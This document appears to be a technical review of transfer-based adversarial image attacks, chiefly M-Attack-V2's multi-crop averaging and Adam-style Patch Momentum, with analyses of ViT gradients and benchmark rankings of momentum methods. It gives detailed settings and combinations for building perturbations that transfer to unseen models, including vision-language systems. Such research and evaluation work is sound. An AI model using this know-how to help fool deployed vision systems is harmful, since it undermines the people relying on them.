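With $K = 10$, a result of 0.2 requires $c$ to be only 0.024. M-Attack-V2 also uses different surrogates and target references, so part of its improvement may come from those, and $c$ could be even smaller.

This helps explain how M-Attack can work, though inefficiently, with nearly orthogonal gradients. The attack adds each step to the image, so the shared part of the gradients grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the crop noise grows only with its square root. At $c = 0.024$, the shared part of a sum of 300 gradients would be about 2.7 times as long as the noise, assuming the shared direction stays the same and ignoring the sign function and the budget.

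### What a shift does to a patch

Zhao and colleagues' first explanation is that ViTs are sensitive to translation, because they divide every input along the same fixed grid. The grid is aligned with the crop's edges, so when the crop moves, the grid falls on different parts of the picture.

The first layer of a ViT shows why this affects gradients. It turns the pixels $x_p$ of patch $p$ into a vector, or token, $z_p = E x_p + b_p$, where $E$ is a matrix of learned weights and $b_p$ contains the information about position. The gradient at the $j$-th pixel value of the patch is

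$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{p,j}} = E_j^{\top}\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_p}$$

where $E_j$ is the $j$-th column of $E$. If the crop moves by a few pixels, the same point in the picture takes a different place within its patch, or lands in the next patch. The model then multiplies it by another column of weights. The token's own gradient changes as well, since the patch now has different contents, and attention passes the change on to every other token.

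Uneven gradients lower the similarity further. Zhao and colleagues describe the gradients of ViTs as spiky, with a few values much larger than the rest, and note that a mismatch of a few pixels can then ruin the similarity. Suppose 1% of the values are 30 times as large as the others. These spikes account for 90% of the gradient's squared length. If they fall on different pixels in two crops, the cosine similarity is only about 0.1, even when the remaining 98% of the values are identical.

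M-Attack takes the sign of each gradient, so in that example its two steps would move at least 98% of the values in the same direction. The cosine between raw gradients could therefore greatly exaggerate how much the attack's steps disagree. Comparing the signs would show whether it does. Spikes still affect a momentum buffer, because it adds gradients before the attack takes the sign.

The best evidence that the architecture is responsible is a comparison with ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Zhao and colleagues show that when two crops overlap heavily, ResNet-50's gradient pattern stays consistent, while a ViT's changes dramatically. But they compare pictures of the gradients and give no similarity figures for ResNet-50. The two networks also differ in ways other than how they handle patches.

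The curves also do not isolate the effect of a shift. Random crops differ in size, so enlarging them changes the scale of the picture as well as its position. The shifts are also often large. After enlargement to 224 pixels, two equal-sized crops that are offset only horizontally and have an IoU of 0.8 are about 25 pixels apart, which is more than one 16-pixel patch. A one-pixel shift gives an IoU of 0.99, so the effect of small shifts appears only where the IoU is close to 1.

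A more direct test would use a single encoder with 16-pixel patches and move the crop by exactly 16 pixels. Most patches would then have the same contents in new positions. If gradient similarity recovered at shifts that line up with the patch grid and fell at shifts in between, the grid would be the main cause. If it stayed low, position information, attention or the new pixels at the edge would be more likely causes.

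Earlier experiments with the translation-invariant method, TIM, offer some indirect evidence, because its blurring relies on gradients that hardly change under small shifts. In *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) built adversarial images on four ViTs and found that TIM had a lower average success rate than I-FGSM against eight ViTs (20.9% versus 26.2%), which they attribute to the weaker translation invariance of ViTs. But with the same surrogates, TIM had a higher average than I-FGSM against four ordinary convolutional networks (20.8% versus 14.2%). If blurring simply spoiled the gradients of ViT surrogates, it should have lowered the success rate there too. TIM's effect therefore also depends on the victim model, so these results only partly support Zhao and colleagues' explanation.

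### A target that moves

Their second explanation concerns the target picture. M-Attack crops both pictures in the same way, but the crops have different effects, as the gradient for one encoder makes clear. Let $u$ and $t$ be the embeddings of the source and target crops, scaled to length 1, and $c$ the cosine between them. The gradient of $c$ with respect to the pixels is

$$\nabla_{x'}\, c = \frac{1}{r}\, A^{\top}(t - c\,u)$$

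where $r$ is the length of the source embedding before scaling and $A$ is the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the pixels. The source crop determines $A$, $r$ and $u$, so it sets how the attack sees and changes the image. The target crop enters only through $t$, the point towards which the attack pulls the embedding. A new target crop thus moves the goal itself. It may contain mostly background, or leave out the object that the attacker wants the victim to describe.

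The formula also suggests that this problem grows during the attack. Take two target crops whose embeddings have a cosine of 0.8 with each other and $c$ with the source. The two directions $t - cu$ then have a cosine of

$$\frac{0.8 - c^2}{1 - c^2}$$

which is 0.78 when $c$ is 0.3 and 0.61 when $c$ is 0.7. The closer the source comes to the target, the more the differences between target crops matter. The 0.8 is only an illustration, and $A$ can stretch or shrink these differences on the way back to the pixels.

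It is hard to tell from the measurements how much target cropping contributes. With the target fixed, the similarity at typical overlaps is already below 0.1, so a moving target can lower it only a little further. The near-zero figure for successive steps also includes the effect of one update to the image. To isolate the target's effect, one would hold the source crop and the image fixed and change only the target crop.

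Target cropping may not harm the finished image, even if it destabilises the gradients. In the first paper, the attack worked about equally well with and without it. Zhao and colleagues accept that varied targets can be useful because they cover more of the intended meaning. They object mainly to using drastic crops to get that variety. M-Attack-V2 uses milder changes and a few similar pictures instead.

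### Earlier remedies for vision transformers

Wei and colleagues had already looked for ways to vary the input of a ViT without moving its grid. At each step, their PatchOut attack picks 130 of the model's 196 patches at random. With $M$ equal to 1 in the chosen patches and 0 elsewhere, it computes the loss at

$$x + M \odot \delta$$

where δ is the perturbation so far and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The other patches appear in their original state and receive no update. Each step therefore has to work with a different part of the perturbation missing, much as dropout trains a network with some of its units switched off.

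With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, PatchOut raised the average success rate on other ViTs from 27.0% to 34.9%. Larger perturbations are unlikely to explain the gain, because a patch takes part in only about two thirds of the ten steps on average. At 1.6 levels per step, it can therefore move by about 10.6 levels, compared with 16 in the plain attack. When Wei and colleagues also added a reward for a larger L2 norm, as Chen and colleagues had done, the rate rose to 48.8%. That gain of 21.9 points is more than the combined gains from the two changes made separately (8.0 and 10.8), perhaps because the reward makes up for the movement lost to PatchOut.

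Their other remedy, Pay No Attention, treats the attention weights as constants. A gradient can flow back through these weights as well as through the vectors they mix, and the method drops the part that passes through the weights. By itself it raised the success rate on ViTs to 42.5%, more than PatchOut did, and all three changes together gave 59.2%. Gradients through the attention weights seem specific to one model. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' account of how a shift spreads through attention, but the experiment used no crops, so it did not test that account.

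Momentum added little to this combination when the victims were ViTs. By itself, it had raised the average success rate on them from 26.2% to 49.1%. With momentum, the combined attack reached 59.7%. Without it, the rate was 59.2% using ViT-B/16 alone as the surrogate, or 58.7% averaged over four surrogates. (The caption and the numbers are inconsistent about which is the right comparison.) Momentum still added at least six points against ordinary convolutional networks. Some of its benefit between ViTs may come from suppressing the same model-specific gradients that the combined attack already suppresses.

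*Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization* (2023) describes Token Gradient Regularization (TGR), which reduces the variance of the gradient as it passes back through each block of the ViT, then uses the result to update the image. TGR does this to the gradients of individual tokens in the attention layers, in the calculations that feed them, and in the small networks between them. The variance it reduces is the spread of values within one backward pass, not the variation between crops. TGR may still help with crops, because spikes in a few tokens are one reason gradients from different crops differ.

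The resulting images fool some victim models more often than others. *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems* (2024) used TGR to build images on three ViTs and tested them on various other models. For images built on one of the three, CaiT-S/24, FALcon and GFNet were the most robust models without adversarial training. Both examine a picture through a series of glimpses.

The patch-wise iterative attack in *Patch-wise Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Network* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) is an older method with a similar name, but its patches are small neighbourhoods of pixels, unrelated to the grid of a ViT or to random crops. It is also abbreviated PI-FGSM, like the look-ahead attack of Wang and colleagues. This attack multiplies the usual step size by an amplification factor, so pixels soon reach the limit of the budget, ε. I-FGSM would cut off any change beyond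 ε, but the patch-wise attack passes the excess to the surrounding pixels. If ε is 16 and a pixel's accumulated change reaches 22, for example, the excess of 6 goes to its neighbours.

Gao and colleagues reasoned that a network's response to a pixel also depends on the surrounding pixels, and that different networks rely on different regions of an image. A perturbation that covers neighbourhoods of pixels should therefore transfer better than one made of isolated pixels. An attack can combine their method with momentum, because the method spreads each step's change over neighbouring pixels while momentum accumulates gradients over successive steps.

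## What is Patch Momentum, and is it more than ordinary momentum?

Patch Momentum is the rule M-Attack-V2 uses to turn gradients from random crops into changes to the image. The algorithm is Adam with a final step that keeps the image within the perturbation budget. The new parts are the input gradient, which already combines ten crops and several target pictures, and Zhao and colleagues' interpretation of the momentum buffer as a replay of old crops.

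### One step of M-Attack-V2

M-Attack compares one random crop of the source with one view of the target at each step. The objective in M-Attack-V2 is the average of this comparison over all possible crops and over many embeddings that express the target's meaning. The attack cannot compute that average exactly, so it estimates it from a sample at each step.

The attack draws $K = 10$ random crops of the current image, computes a gradient for each and averages them. This is Multi-Crop Alignment (MCA). It compares every crop with the target picture and also with $P = 2$ related pictures, which is Auxiliary Target Alignment (ATA). With cosine similarity as the measure, the combined gradient for one encoder $f$ is

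$$g_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_{x'}\Big[\cos\big(f(T_k(x')),\,y_0\big) + \frac{\lambda}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\cos\big(f(T_k(x')),\,y_p\big)\Big]$$

Here $T_k$ is the $k$-th crop, $y_0$ is the embedding of the target picture, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the embeddings of the related pictures. $y_1$ and $y_2$ share a weight of λ = 0.3. The attack also averages over four CLIP encoders with patches of 14, 16 and 32 pixels.

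The result enters Adam's two moving averages, with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99:

$$m_i = 0.9\,m_{i-1} + 0.1\,g_i, \qquad v_i = 0.99\,v_{i-1} + 0.01\,g_i^2$$

After the usual corrections for starting at zero, the attack divides the first average by the square root of the second and moves the image:

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{x_i + \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_i}{\sqrt{\hat v_i}+\eta}\Big\}$$

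The constant η only prevents division by zero. The step size α is 1.275 levels, the budget ε is 16, and the attack takes 300 steps.

### Averaging ten crops, and Theorem 1

MCA is an unbiased estimate, meaning that the average over ten crops has the same expected value as the average over all crops. Zhao and colleagues found that the loss improved faster with ten crops than with one, and somewhat faster still with a hundred. Their Theorem 1 bounds the noise that remains:

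$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k\Big) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2$$

Here μ is the average gradient over all crops, $g_k - \mu$ is the residual of one crop, and σ² is again the crop noise. The correlation $\bar\rho$ is the average cosine between the residuals of two crops.

They argue that $\bar\rho$ is not zero because all the crops come from the same image. But whatever the image contributes to every crop's gradient is already part of μ, and the residuals leave it out. On their project page, Zhao and colleagues describe the crops as independent. For independent crops of a fixed image with a fixed target,

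$$\mathbb{E}\,\langle g_k-\mu,\; g_\ell-\mu\rangle = \langle \mathbb{E}[g_k-\mu],\; \mathbb{E}[g_\ell-\mu]\rangle = 0$$

so the variance is exactly $\sigma^2/K$, and the theorem's second term is unnecessary.

The proof also contains an error. Let $a$ and $b$ be the lengths of two residuals and ρ the cosine between them. The proof needs

$$\mathbb{E}[\rho\,ab] \le \mathbb{E}[\rho]\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[b^2]}$$

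and cites the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. That inequality does bound the average of $ab$, but it does not allow ρ to come out of the average as a separate factor. The residuals may point the same way mainly when they are long, and then the left side can exceed the right.

A small example that is not in the paper shows this with two residuals that are single numbers. Half the time, both are 10 or both are −10, with equal probability. The rest of the time, one is 1 and the other is −1. The cosine is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second, so it averages zero, and the theorem's upper bound on the variance of their mean is $\sigma^2/2$, or 25.25. The mean is actually 10 or −10 half the time and zero otherwise, so its variance is 50.

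The theorem therefore does not hold in general for dependent crops. The bound holds for independent crops, but for a different reason: $\bar\rho$ is then the squared length of the average residual direction, which cannot be negative, so the second term only makes the bound looser than necessary. The error does not weaken the case for MCA, because the correct result is simpler and more favourable.

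The target views could still introduce correlated noise. The objective, as Zhao and colleagues write it, uses the same target views for all ten crops in a step. If one of those views is unrepresentative, it shifts all ten gradients in a similar wrong direction, and averaging over crops cannot remove the error. However, their compute estimate counts the auxiliary pictures again for every crop. If the code also draws new target views for every crop, these errors are independent too.

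The estimate that M-Attack-V2's single-crop gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.024 between successive steps assumes that all the noise comes from independent crops. If it all came from target views that the ten crops share, averaging the crops would not reduce it, and the single-crop similarity would be about 0.2, the same as for the averaged gradients. Zhao and colleagues do not make either calculation. Their measurements for M-Attack favour the lower end of this range, because its gradients had almost no similarity between steps. With ten independent crops, even a single-crop similarity of 0.1 would have risen to 0.53, well above 0.2. But M-Attack used different surrogates and changed the target more strongly, so its figures do not settle the value for M-Attack-V2.

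### What the related pictures add

Zhao and colleagues choose the auxiliary pictures from the training set of COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, by taking those whose CLIP embeddings are closest to the target's. At each step, the attack slightly changes the target and the auxiliary pictures with a crop that keeps at least 90% of the area, a horizontal flip half the time and a rotation of up to 15 degrees. M-Attack's target crops could remove up to half of the picture.

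Their stated aim is to explore the target's meaning without moving too far from it. The formula for $g_i$ allows a simpler description. If $u$ is the source crop's embedding and all embeddings have length 1, the cosines are dot products and add up to

$$u\cdot\big(y_0 + 0.15\,y_1 + 0.15\,y_2\big)$$

For each encoder, the three targets therefore act as one blended target, with 77% of the weight on the original picture and 11.5% on each of the other two. If random changes disturb each embedding equally and independently, blending reduces the variance of the target by about 38%. The milder crops probably reduce it too, but no measurements separate the two effects.

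Theorem 2 is meant to justify this design. It concerns drift, the expected distance between the embedding of a changed picture and that of the original target. Suppose the embedding changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the pixels. Let $a$ bound the average pixel change in M-Attack, $\tilde a$ the much smaller one in M-Attack-V2, and $d$ the average distance between an auxiliary picture's embedding and the target's. The theorem gives

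$$\text{drift in M-Attack} \le La, \qquad \text{drift of an auxiliary picture} \le L\tilde a + d$$

Both bounds follow from the assumptions, but a smaller upper bound on drift does not mean that the drift itself is smaller. By the same reasoning, applying the mild changes to the target image alone would give a bound of $L\tilde a$, which is smaller than the bound with auxiliary images. The theorem therefore supports milder changes but not auxiliary images, which have to be justified by the variety they add.

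The suggested estimate of $d$ also needs a correction. Zhao and colleagues use $2(1-c)$, where $c$ is the cosine between the two embeddings, but for embeddings of length 1 this is the squared distance. When $c = 0.8$, the formula gives 0.40, while the distance is 0.63.

### Adam with one buffer for the whole image

The argument for replay starts from the momentum buffer at a single pixel. Let $M_i$ be the set of pixels that the crops cover at step $i$, and let $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ be 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. For pixel $k$, the buffer is

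$$m_i(k) = (1-\beta)\sum_{j\ge 0}\beta^{\,j}\;\mathbf{1}\{k\in M_{i-j}\}\;g_{i-j}(k)$$

Zhao and colleagues reason that directions shared by many crops accumulate in this sum, while directions specific to one crop fade. On this view, momentum is a form of MCA spread over time, and in a long run it reduces noise as much as averaging 19 fresh gradients would, in addition to the averaging within each step.

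The formula describes any momentum buffer that receives crop gradients. The gradient is already zero at pixels outside the crops, so the condition in braces only shows the role of the crops and doesn't change the result. "Patch" here refers to the random crops. The full algorithm keeps one $m$ and one $v$, each the size of the image, with no separate buffer for each crop or ViT patch, and it never compares crops with one another. The update is identical to the one Kingma and Ba published in 2014, except for the clipping and the plus sign, which is needed because the attack increases similarity.

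Earlier transfer attacks had also used Adam-style momentum. Yin and colleagues built AI-FGM on it in 2020, and Li and colleagues tried an Adam version of M-Attack itself. The update in M-Attack-V2 is ordinary momentum in that sense, and replay is an explanation of what it does when each gradient comes from different crops. This explanation makes testable predictions. If the main benefit is less crop noise, momentum should help most with one crop per step and less as $K$ grows. An attack without momentum but with about 190 fresh crops per step should then move in nearly the same directions as one with ten crops and β₁ = 0.9, provided it keeps the same scaling by $\sqrt{v}$ and the image changes little between steps.

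The buffer lags behind the current image, so unlike MCA's average, it is a biased estimate for that image. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ adds another difference, because the expected value of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the expected values. Even with unbiased gradients, the expected step is therefore generally not proportional to the average gradient.

The first version of Zhao and colleagues' paper, released in February 2026, calls the buffer a "streaming" MCA and the second moment's scaling "essential", although it acknowledges that momentum does not directly make the gradients more similar. The latest version, from October 2026, keeps the same update but claims less for it, describing Patch Momentum as a low-overhead accumulator that strengthens recurring directions without replacing MCA or ATA. It also describes a variant that uses the MI-FGSM update. This variant receives the same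 crop gradients and replays them just as well, so replay is not specific to Adam.

The latest version also varies the momentum coefficient from 0.2 to 1.2, which extends beyond Adam's valid range. At 1, Adam's corrected average becomes zero divided by zero, and at 1.2 the first ten gradients would keep 84% of the weight until the end of the attack. The range makes more sense for the MI-FGSM version, whose fading sum is well defined at 1 and above.

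### Can replay keep the corners alive?

Random crops cover the centre of an image far more often than its edges. Li and colleagues saw this effect in M-Attack's perturbations, where the centre collected detail shared by many crops and the margins showed more varied detail. Zhao and colleagues suggest that replay helps because gradients at rarely covered pixels, such as corner pixels, stay in the buffer until another crop covers them.

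How well this works depends on how long a pixel goes between crops that include it. As a rough estimate that is not from the paper, a corner pixel lies inside only about 2% of crops if they are square, cover between half and all of a 224 by 224 pixel image, and are equally likely to land in any position.

| Crops per step | Steps in which a crop covers the corner pixel | Average wait | Share of a gradient's weight left after the wait |
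|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50 steps | 0.5% |
| 10 | 18% | 5.5 steps | 56% |

With one crop per step, the buffer would lose nearly all of the corner's gradient before another crop covered the corner, but with ten it keeps more than half. Most of the improvement at the corners therefore comes from MCA, and replay only supplies gradient during the short gaps between crops that cover them.

Adam's scaling helps the corners in another way. Suppose a pixel receives the same gradient in a fraction $q$ of the steps and none in the rest. Its average gradient and average squared gradient are both proportional to $q$, so the ratio $m/\sqrt{v}$ is close to $\sqrt{q}$. For a corner pixel with $q$ = 0.18, this ratio is about 0.42, so the pixel moves about 42% as far as one that receives the same gradient at every step. With momentum but no scaling, it would move only 18% as far.

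### One large gradient can last a long time

Zhao and colleagues also expect dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ to stop the spikes in ViT gradients from dominating the accumulated direction.

It does prevent one pixel from dominating the others. Kingma and Ba showed that no step is larger than α when $1-\beta_1$ equals $\sqrt{1-\beta_2}$. The chosen values meet this condition, since both sides are 0.1. With β₂ at 0.99, a gradient that follows a long run of zeros produces a step of α, which is 1.275 levels, whereas Adam's default of 0.999 would produce a step of 3.2α.

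Within a single pixel, however, a spike can dominate for many steps. If the gradient at a pixel usually varies randomly around zero with a typical size of 1, a single value of 30 adds 3 to the momentum buffer, where the ordinary noise has a typical size of only 0.23. The spike's contribution shrinks by 10% per step, so it stays above the noise for about 24 steps. In total, the spike alone would push the pixel 12 to 13 levels, most of the 16-level budget, though clipping may cut the movement short and later gradients may reverse it.

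This estimate, again not from the paper, weakens the idea that the buffer builds a consensus among crops, because a pixel can take nearly a full step either when many gradients agree or when one recent gradient was very large. With Adam, the two cases differ later, as the effect of a single spike fades while steady gradients keep the pixel moving. The MI-FGSM version has even less protection against spikes, because it has no second average and moves the pixel by a full step for as long as the spike determines the buffer's sign.

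MCA reduces the problem by averaging gradients over crops before the result reaches the buffer. A spike that appears in only one of ten crops enters the buffer at a tenth of its size. But a spike that comes from the target, or from an image feature that all the crops share, may survive the averaging.

### Are the old gradients still informative?

Zhao and colleagues rely on small steps to keep gradients from earlier images informative. Over nine steps, the average age of a gradient in the buffer, a pixel can move at most 11.5 levels. Most pixels move less, because Adam shortens the steps when gradients disagree. The measured similarity of 0.2, which implies noise with four times the squared size of the signal, gives a way to estimate by how much. Suppose the proportion is the same at every pixel. The average step is then

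$$\alpha\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+4}} \approx 0.45\,\alpha \approx 0.57 \text{ levels}$$

| Gradient at the pixel | Typical movement in nine steps | Share of the 16-level limit |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly steady | 11.5 levels | 72% |
| Signal and noise as measured | about 5 levels | 32% |
| Pure noise | about 2.3 levels | 14% |

These figures, which Zhao and colleagues do not give, make their argument more plausible than the maximum of 11.5 levels alone does. But a movement of 5 levels across much of the image is not negligible, and distance in pixel values does not measure how much the gradient has changed. ViT gradients change a great deal when a crop shifts, but they may not respond as strongly to small changes in pixel values. One could measure the change in the gradient by averaging gradients over several hundred crops of each of two images nine steps apart and comparing the averages. High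 similarity would support replay, whereas much of the buffer would be out of date if the similarity were low.

Staleness probably matters most early in the attack. A pixel with steady gradients reaches the limit in 13 of the 300 steps, and one with the measured proportion of noise reaches it in about 28. Clipping then holds the pixel there until the buffer changes sign, so the image changes less and old gradients stay relevant for longer. But many pixels never stay at the limit. The average change in M-Attack-V2's finished images is about 10 levels, so part of the image may keep changing throughout the attack.

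## Which momentum methods transfer best between image classifiers?

The success rates so far come mostly from the papers that introduced each attack, which used different surrogates, images and settings. Ranking the attacks requires running them all under the same conditions, and two groups have done this on a large scale. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents TA-Bench, which implements more than 30 attacks. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than a hundred and compares them using a shared code library called TransferAttack. *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller benchmark of ten methods.

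Both large benchmarks come from researchers who also develop attacks. Xiaosen Wang, first author of the 2026 review, co-invented VMI-FGSM and EMI-FGSM, and Zhijin Ge was first author of the PGN paper. The TA-Bench team has developed other attacks but none of the momentum methods, so it had less stake in how those ranked.

### The ranking after ten steps

The untargeted attacks in the 2026 review use ResNet-50 as the surrogate, with ε = 16 and ten steps of 1.6 levels, on 1,000 ImageNet-type images. The next table averages their success rates over three convolutional victims (VGG-16, MobileNet v2 and Inception v3) and four transformer victims (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin), excluding the surrogate. The review does not list gradient counts, so the table's counts are based on each attack's usual settings.

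| Attack | Gradients per step | Convolutional victims | Transformer victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 1 | 45.2% | 16.0% |
| I-FGSM | 1 | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 49.6% | 22.8% |
| NI-FGSM | 1 | 54.9% | 24.7% |
| MI-FGSM with DIM's random resizing | 1 | 64.8% | 40.5% |
| VMI-FGSM | 21 | 65.0% | 46.7% |
| EMI-FGSM | 11 | 76.9% | 44.4% |
| PGN (flat maximum) | 2 per neighbour | 86.8% | 67.3% |

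On the convolutional victim models, MI-FGSM leads I-FGSM by 20 points but FGSM by only 4. I-FGSM is a weak attack at these settings, so a large lead over it is little evidence that a method transfers well.

MEF transferred best among the gradient-based attacks, averaging 93.6% on the convolutional victims and 81.6% on the transformers. It searches for an image whose loss stays high even at the nearby points where it is lowest. Attacks with adaptive steps transferred much less well. AI-FGTM, an Adam-style attack that replaces the sign function with a smooth curve, averaged 45.0% and 21.4%, below MI-FGSM on both. AdaMSI-FGM, which adapts both the momentum and the step size, performed about the same as NI-FGSM. Wang and colleagues note that both adaptive attacks are newer than VMI-FGSM but transfer worse, and they take this as a sign that the original papers made unfair comparisons.

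### Does the order survive equal compute?

Li and colleagues tested VMI-FGSM's variance correction directly by comparing the method with a baseline that averages gradients from noisy copies of the image without the correction. Both methods took the same number of gradients per step, about 20. Averaged over all the surrogates, the baseline transferred better under both a max-norm and an L2 budget. This agrees with the earlier calculation that the correction mostly cancels out and leaves an average over noisy copies.

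Two other computationally intensive attacks also performed worse than their baselines. One of them, IR, comes from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, the paper with the proof about momentum and interactions. IR penalises interactions while randomly dropping patches of the perturbation. Dropping patches and averaging without the penalty worked better. This suggests that reducing interactions is not what made the attack work, though it doesn't refute the proof.

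Neither benchmark gives EMI-FGSM or PGN a baseline of this kind, so the evidence for them is indirect. EMI-FGSM beat VMI-FGSM by 12 points on convolutional victims with about half the gradients, and lost by only 2 points on transformers, so the number of gradients isn't the only thing that affects transfer. PGN can be compared with DEM, an attack that averages gradients over several resized copies of the image and adds the result to the usual momentum buffer. DEM averaged 91.1% and 65.3% without a flatness penalty, close to PGN's 86.8% and 67.3%. The two may not use the same number of gradients, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it raises the question of how much the penalty itself contributes.

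An attacker who works offline can usually compute a few hundred gradients per image. Comparing attacks at equal compute is therefore less important for judging how dangerous they are than for judging whether the explanations given for them are correct.

### A hundred steps instead of ten

TA-Bench runs every attack for 100 steps of one level each, with ε = 8. Each of ten models is used in turn as the surrogate, with the other nine as victims. All ten classify the 5,000 test images correctly before the attack. The benchmark reports the victims' accuracy, but we use the transfer success rate throughout, which is 100% minus that accuracy.

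Without augmentation, I-FGSM averaged 8.4%, MI-FGSM 12.4%, NI-FGSM 12.2%, and PI-FGSM, which looks ahead along the previous gradient, 12.4%. Momentum still helped after 100 steps, but the choice between the three momentum methods made almost no difference. In its own paper, PI-FGSM beat MI-FGSM by 13 to 17 points using ten steps.

The extra steps may not be the only reason, because the budget, the models and the step size changed too. With the customary α = ε/T, a pixel needs all T steps to reach the edge of the budget. In TA-Bench it needs only eight, and could cross the whole permitted range about six times during the attack. The decay factor may also suit short attacks better than long ones. Li and colleagues used default settings, and if that means μ = 1, the average gradient in the final buffer is about 50 steps old. Varying only the number of steps would isolate their effect, but neither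 benchmark does this.

### Do the gains carry over to vision transformers?

When the victims are transformers, the ten-step ranking stays much the same, except that VMI-FGSM moves slightly ahead of EMI-FGSM. The basic gain from momentum also carries over to transformer surrogates under a max-norm budget. In TA-Bench, momentum without augmentation raised attack success by 5.4 points with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 3.1 with ViT-B, 5.0 with DeiT-B and 3.5 with Swin-B.

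The results differ when the attack uses random augmentation and an L2 budget. TA-Bench tests this case with and without momentum, keeping all other settings the same. Each step uses one copy of the image, randomly augmented by adding noise, resizing, shifting it slightly and dropping half the perturbation's patches, so this is pure gradient replay.

| Surrogate | Without momentum | With momentum (MI-FGSM) | Change in points |
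|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.5% | 57.3% | +3.8 |
| VGG-19 | 40.9% | 44.1% | +3.2 |
| Inception v3 | 25.7% | 27.3% | +1.6 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 25.8% | 25.3% | −0.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 56.4% | 54.7% | −1.6 |
| ViT-B | 54.2% | 55.2% | +1.0 |
| DeiT-B | 50.2% | 49.0% | −1.2 |
| BEiT-B | 56.2% | 55.2% | −1.0 |
| Swin-B | 39.8% | 35.5% | −4.3 |
| MLP-Mixer-B | 36.5% | 38.8% | +2.3 |

Replay added 0.3 points on average. It helped on the three older convolutional networks but hurt on the two newer ones and on three of the four transformers. Researchers developed most momentum attacks on the older convolutional families.

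A small effect is not surprising here. Both versions have the same L2 limit, so momentum can gain little by making a larger perturbation. L2 attacks also normally omit the sign function, and without it replay should remove very little noise from the finished image. Momentum did bring a large gain in Dong and colleagues' L2 experiment, but they used no augmentation, only ten steps, and a single pair of Inception models. It is hard to say which of these differences explains the disagreement.

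Under the max-norm budget, the ten best combinations of augmentation and optimiser all include momentum. Their scores imply that momentum adds at least 0.9 points to the strongest set of augmentations. The gain could be larger, because the benchmark does not list that set without momentum.

The choice of surrogate matters far more than the choice of momentum method. With the strongest combination, adversarial images built on ViT-B succeeded 67.3% of the time, while those built on Inception v3, the worst of the ten surrogates, succeeded only 41.4% of the time. Many of the early momentum papers relied on Inception v3. The surrogate's training also matters, since ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B share an architecture but were trained differently, and their success rates ranged from 63.4% to 67.3%.

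### A better optimiser or a better augmentation?

Augmentation brings the larger gain in both benchmarks, at least when several kinds are combined. In TA-Bench, combining the four augmentations raised MI-FGSM from 12.4% to 57.5% without extra gradients. Replacing MI-FGSM with NI-FGSM or PI-FGSM in that combination changed the result by at most 0.04 points.

Single augmentations improve transfer by amounts closer to momentum's. Noise alone brought I-FGSM to 10.7%, and brightness scaling alone brought it to 11.7%, both slightly below the result with momentum. In the ten-step results, DIM's resizing added 15 points to MI-FGSM on convolutional victims and 18 on transformers. Momentum had added 20 and 10 points, respectively. With one resized copy per step, MI-FGSM also matched VMI-FGSM on convolutional victims, using a twentieth of the computation.

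Adding more augmentation can reduce transfer. Adding SIM's brightness scaling to TA-Bench's best combination lowered the success rate by nearly one percentage point. Li and colleagues suspect that the extra scaling makes the image too unlike the surrogate's training data.

The distinction is less clear among the newest attacks. MEF and PGN count as gradient-based, but both sample points around the image, which is a kind of augmentation. OPS, which combines transformations with random perturbations, has the highest score in the 2026 review. Run with momentum, it averaged 98.7% on convolutional victim models and 94.8% on transformers. Wang and colleagues advise against direct comparisons between categories, since an attacker can use methods from several of them at once. This is sensible advice, but the review does not test combinations, so it doesn't show how much the best optimiser would add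 to OPS.

### How reported gains become inflated

NAA, an attack outside the momentum family, is the clearest example in TA-Bench of a gain that disappears when a method is added to a stronger attack. It targets the middle-layer neurons that matter most to the surrogate's decision. Adding NAA to I-FGSM raised the success rate from 8.4% to 27.4%, but adding it to the best combination of augmentations and momentum changed the rate from 57.6% to 57.4%. A paper that reported only the first comparison would be accurate but misleading. Experimental settings can mislead in the same way, as Zhang and colleagues' retest of I-FGSM and MI-FGSM showed.

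Success rates also depend on which images are tested. The 2026 review counts every adversarial image that the victim misclassifies, including any whose original the victim already got wrong. I-FGSM scores 39.7% against the review's adversarially trained classifier but only 17.7% against ordinary Inception v3. The defended model is unlikely to be so much easier to fool, so many of those successes are probably images that it misclassified before the attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), like TA-Bench, avoids this problem by using only images that every system in the comparison gets right before the attack.

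The same paper argues that at a large budget such as ε = 16, a perturbation may cause errors just by degrading the picture, without exploiting any weakness that the models share. It therefore treats untargeted attacks at ε = 4 as the main test. Neither large benchmark ranks the momentum methods at a budget that small. Li and colleagues also mention a 2022 benchmark by Zhengyu Zhao and five co-authors that draws attention to how visible the perturbations are.

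Other choices have smaller effects. Many papers feed adversarial images straight to the victim model, skipping its usual resizing and cropping. For I-FGSM on ResNet-50, this raised success from 12.2% to 13.8%. Wang and colleagues add that some studies test images without saving them to a file, so their pixel values need not be whole numbers. They also report that the newer published ResNet weights are more robust than the old ones.

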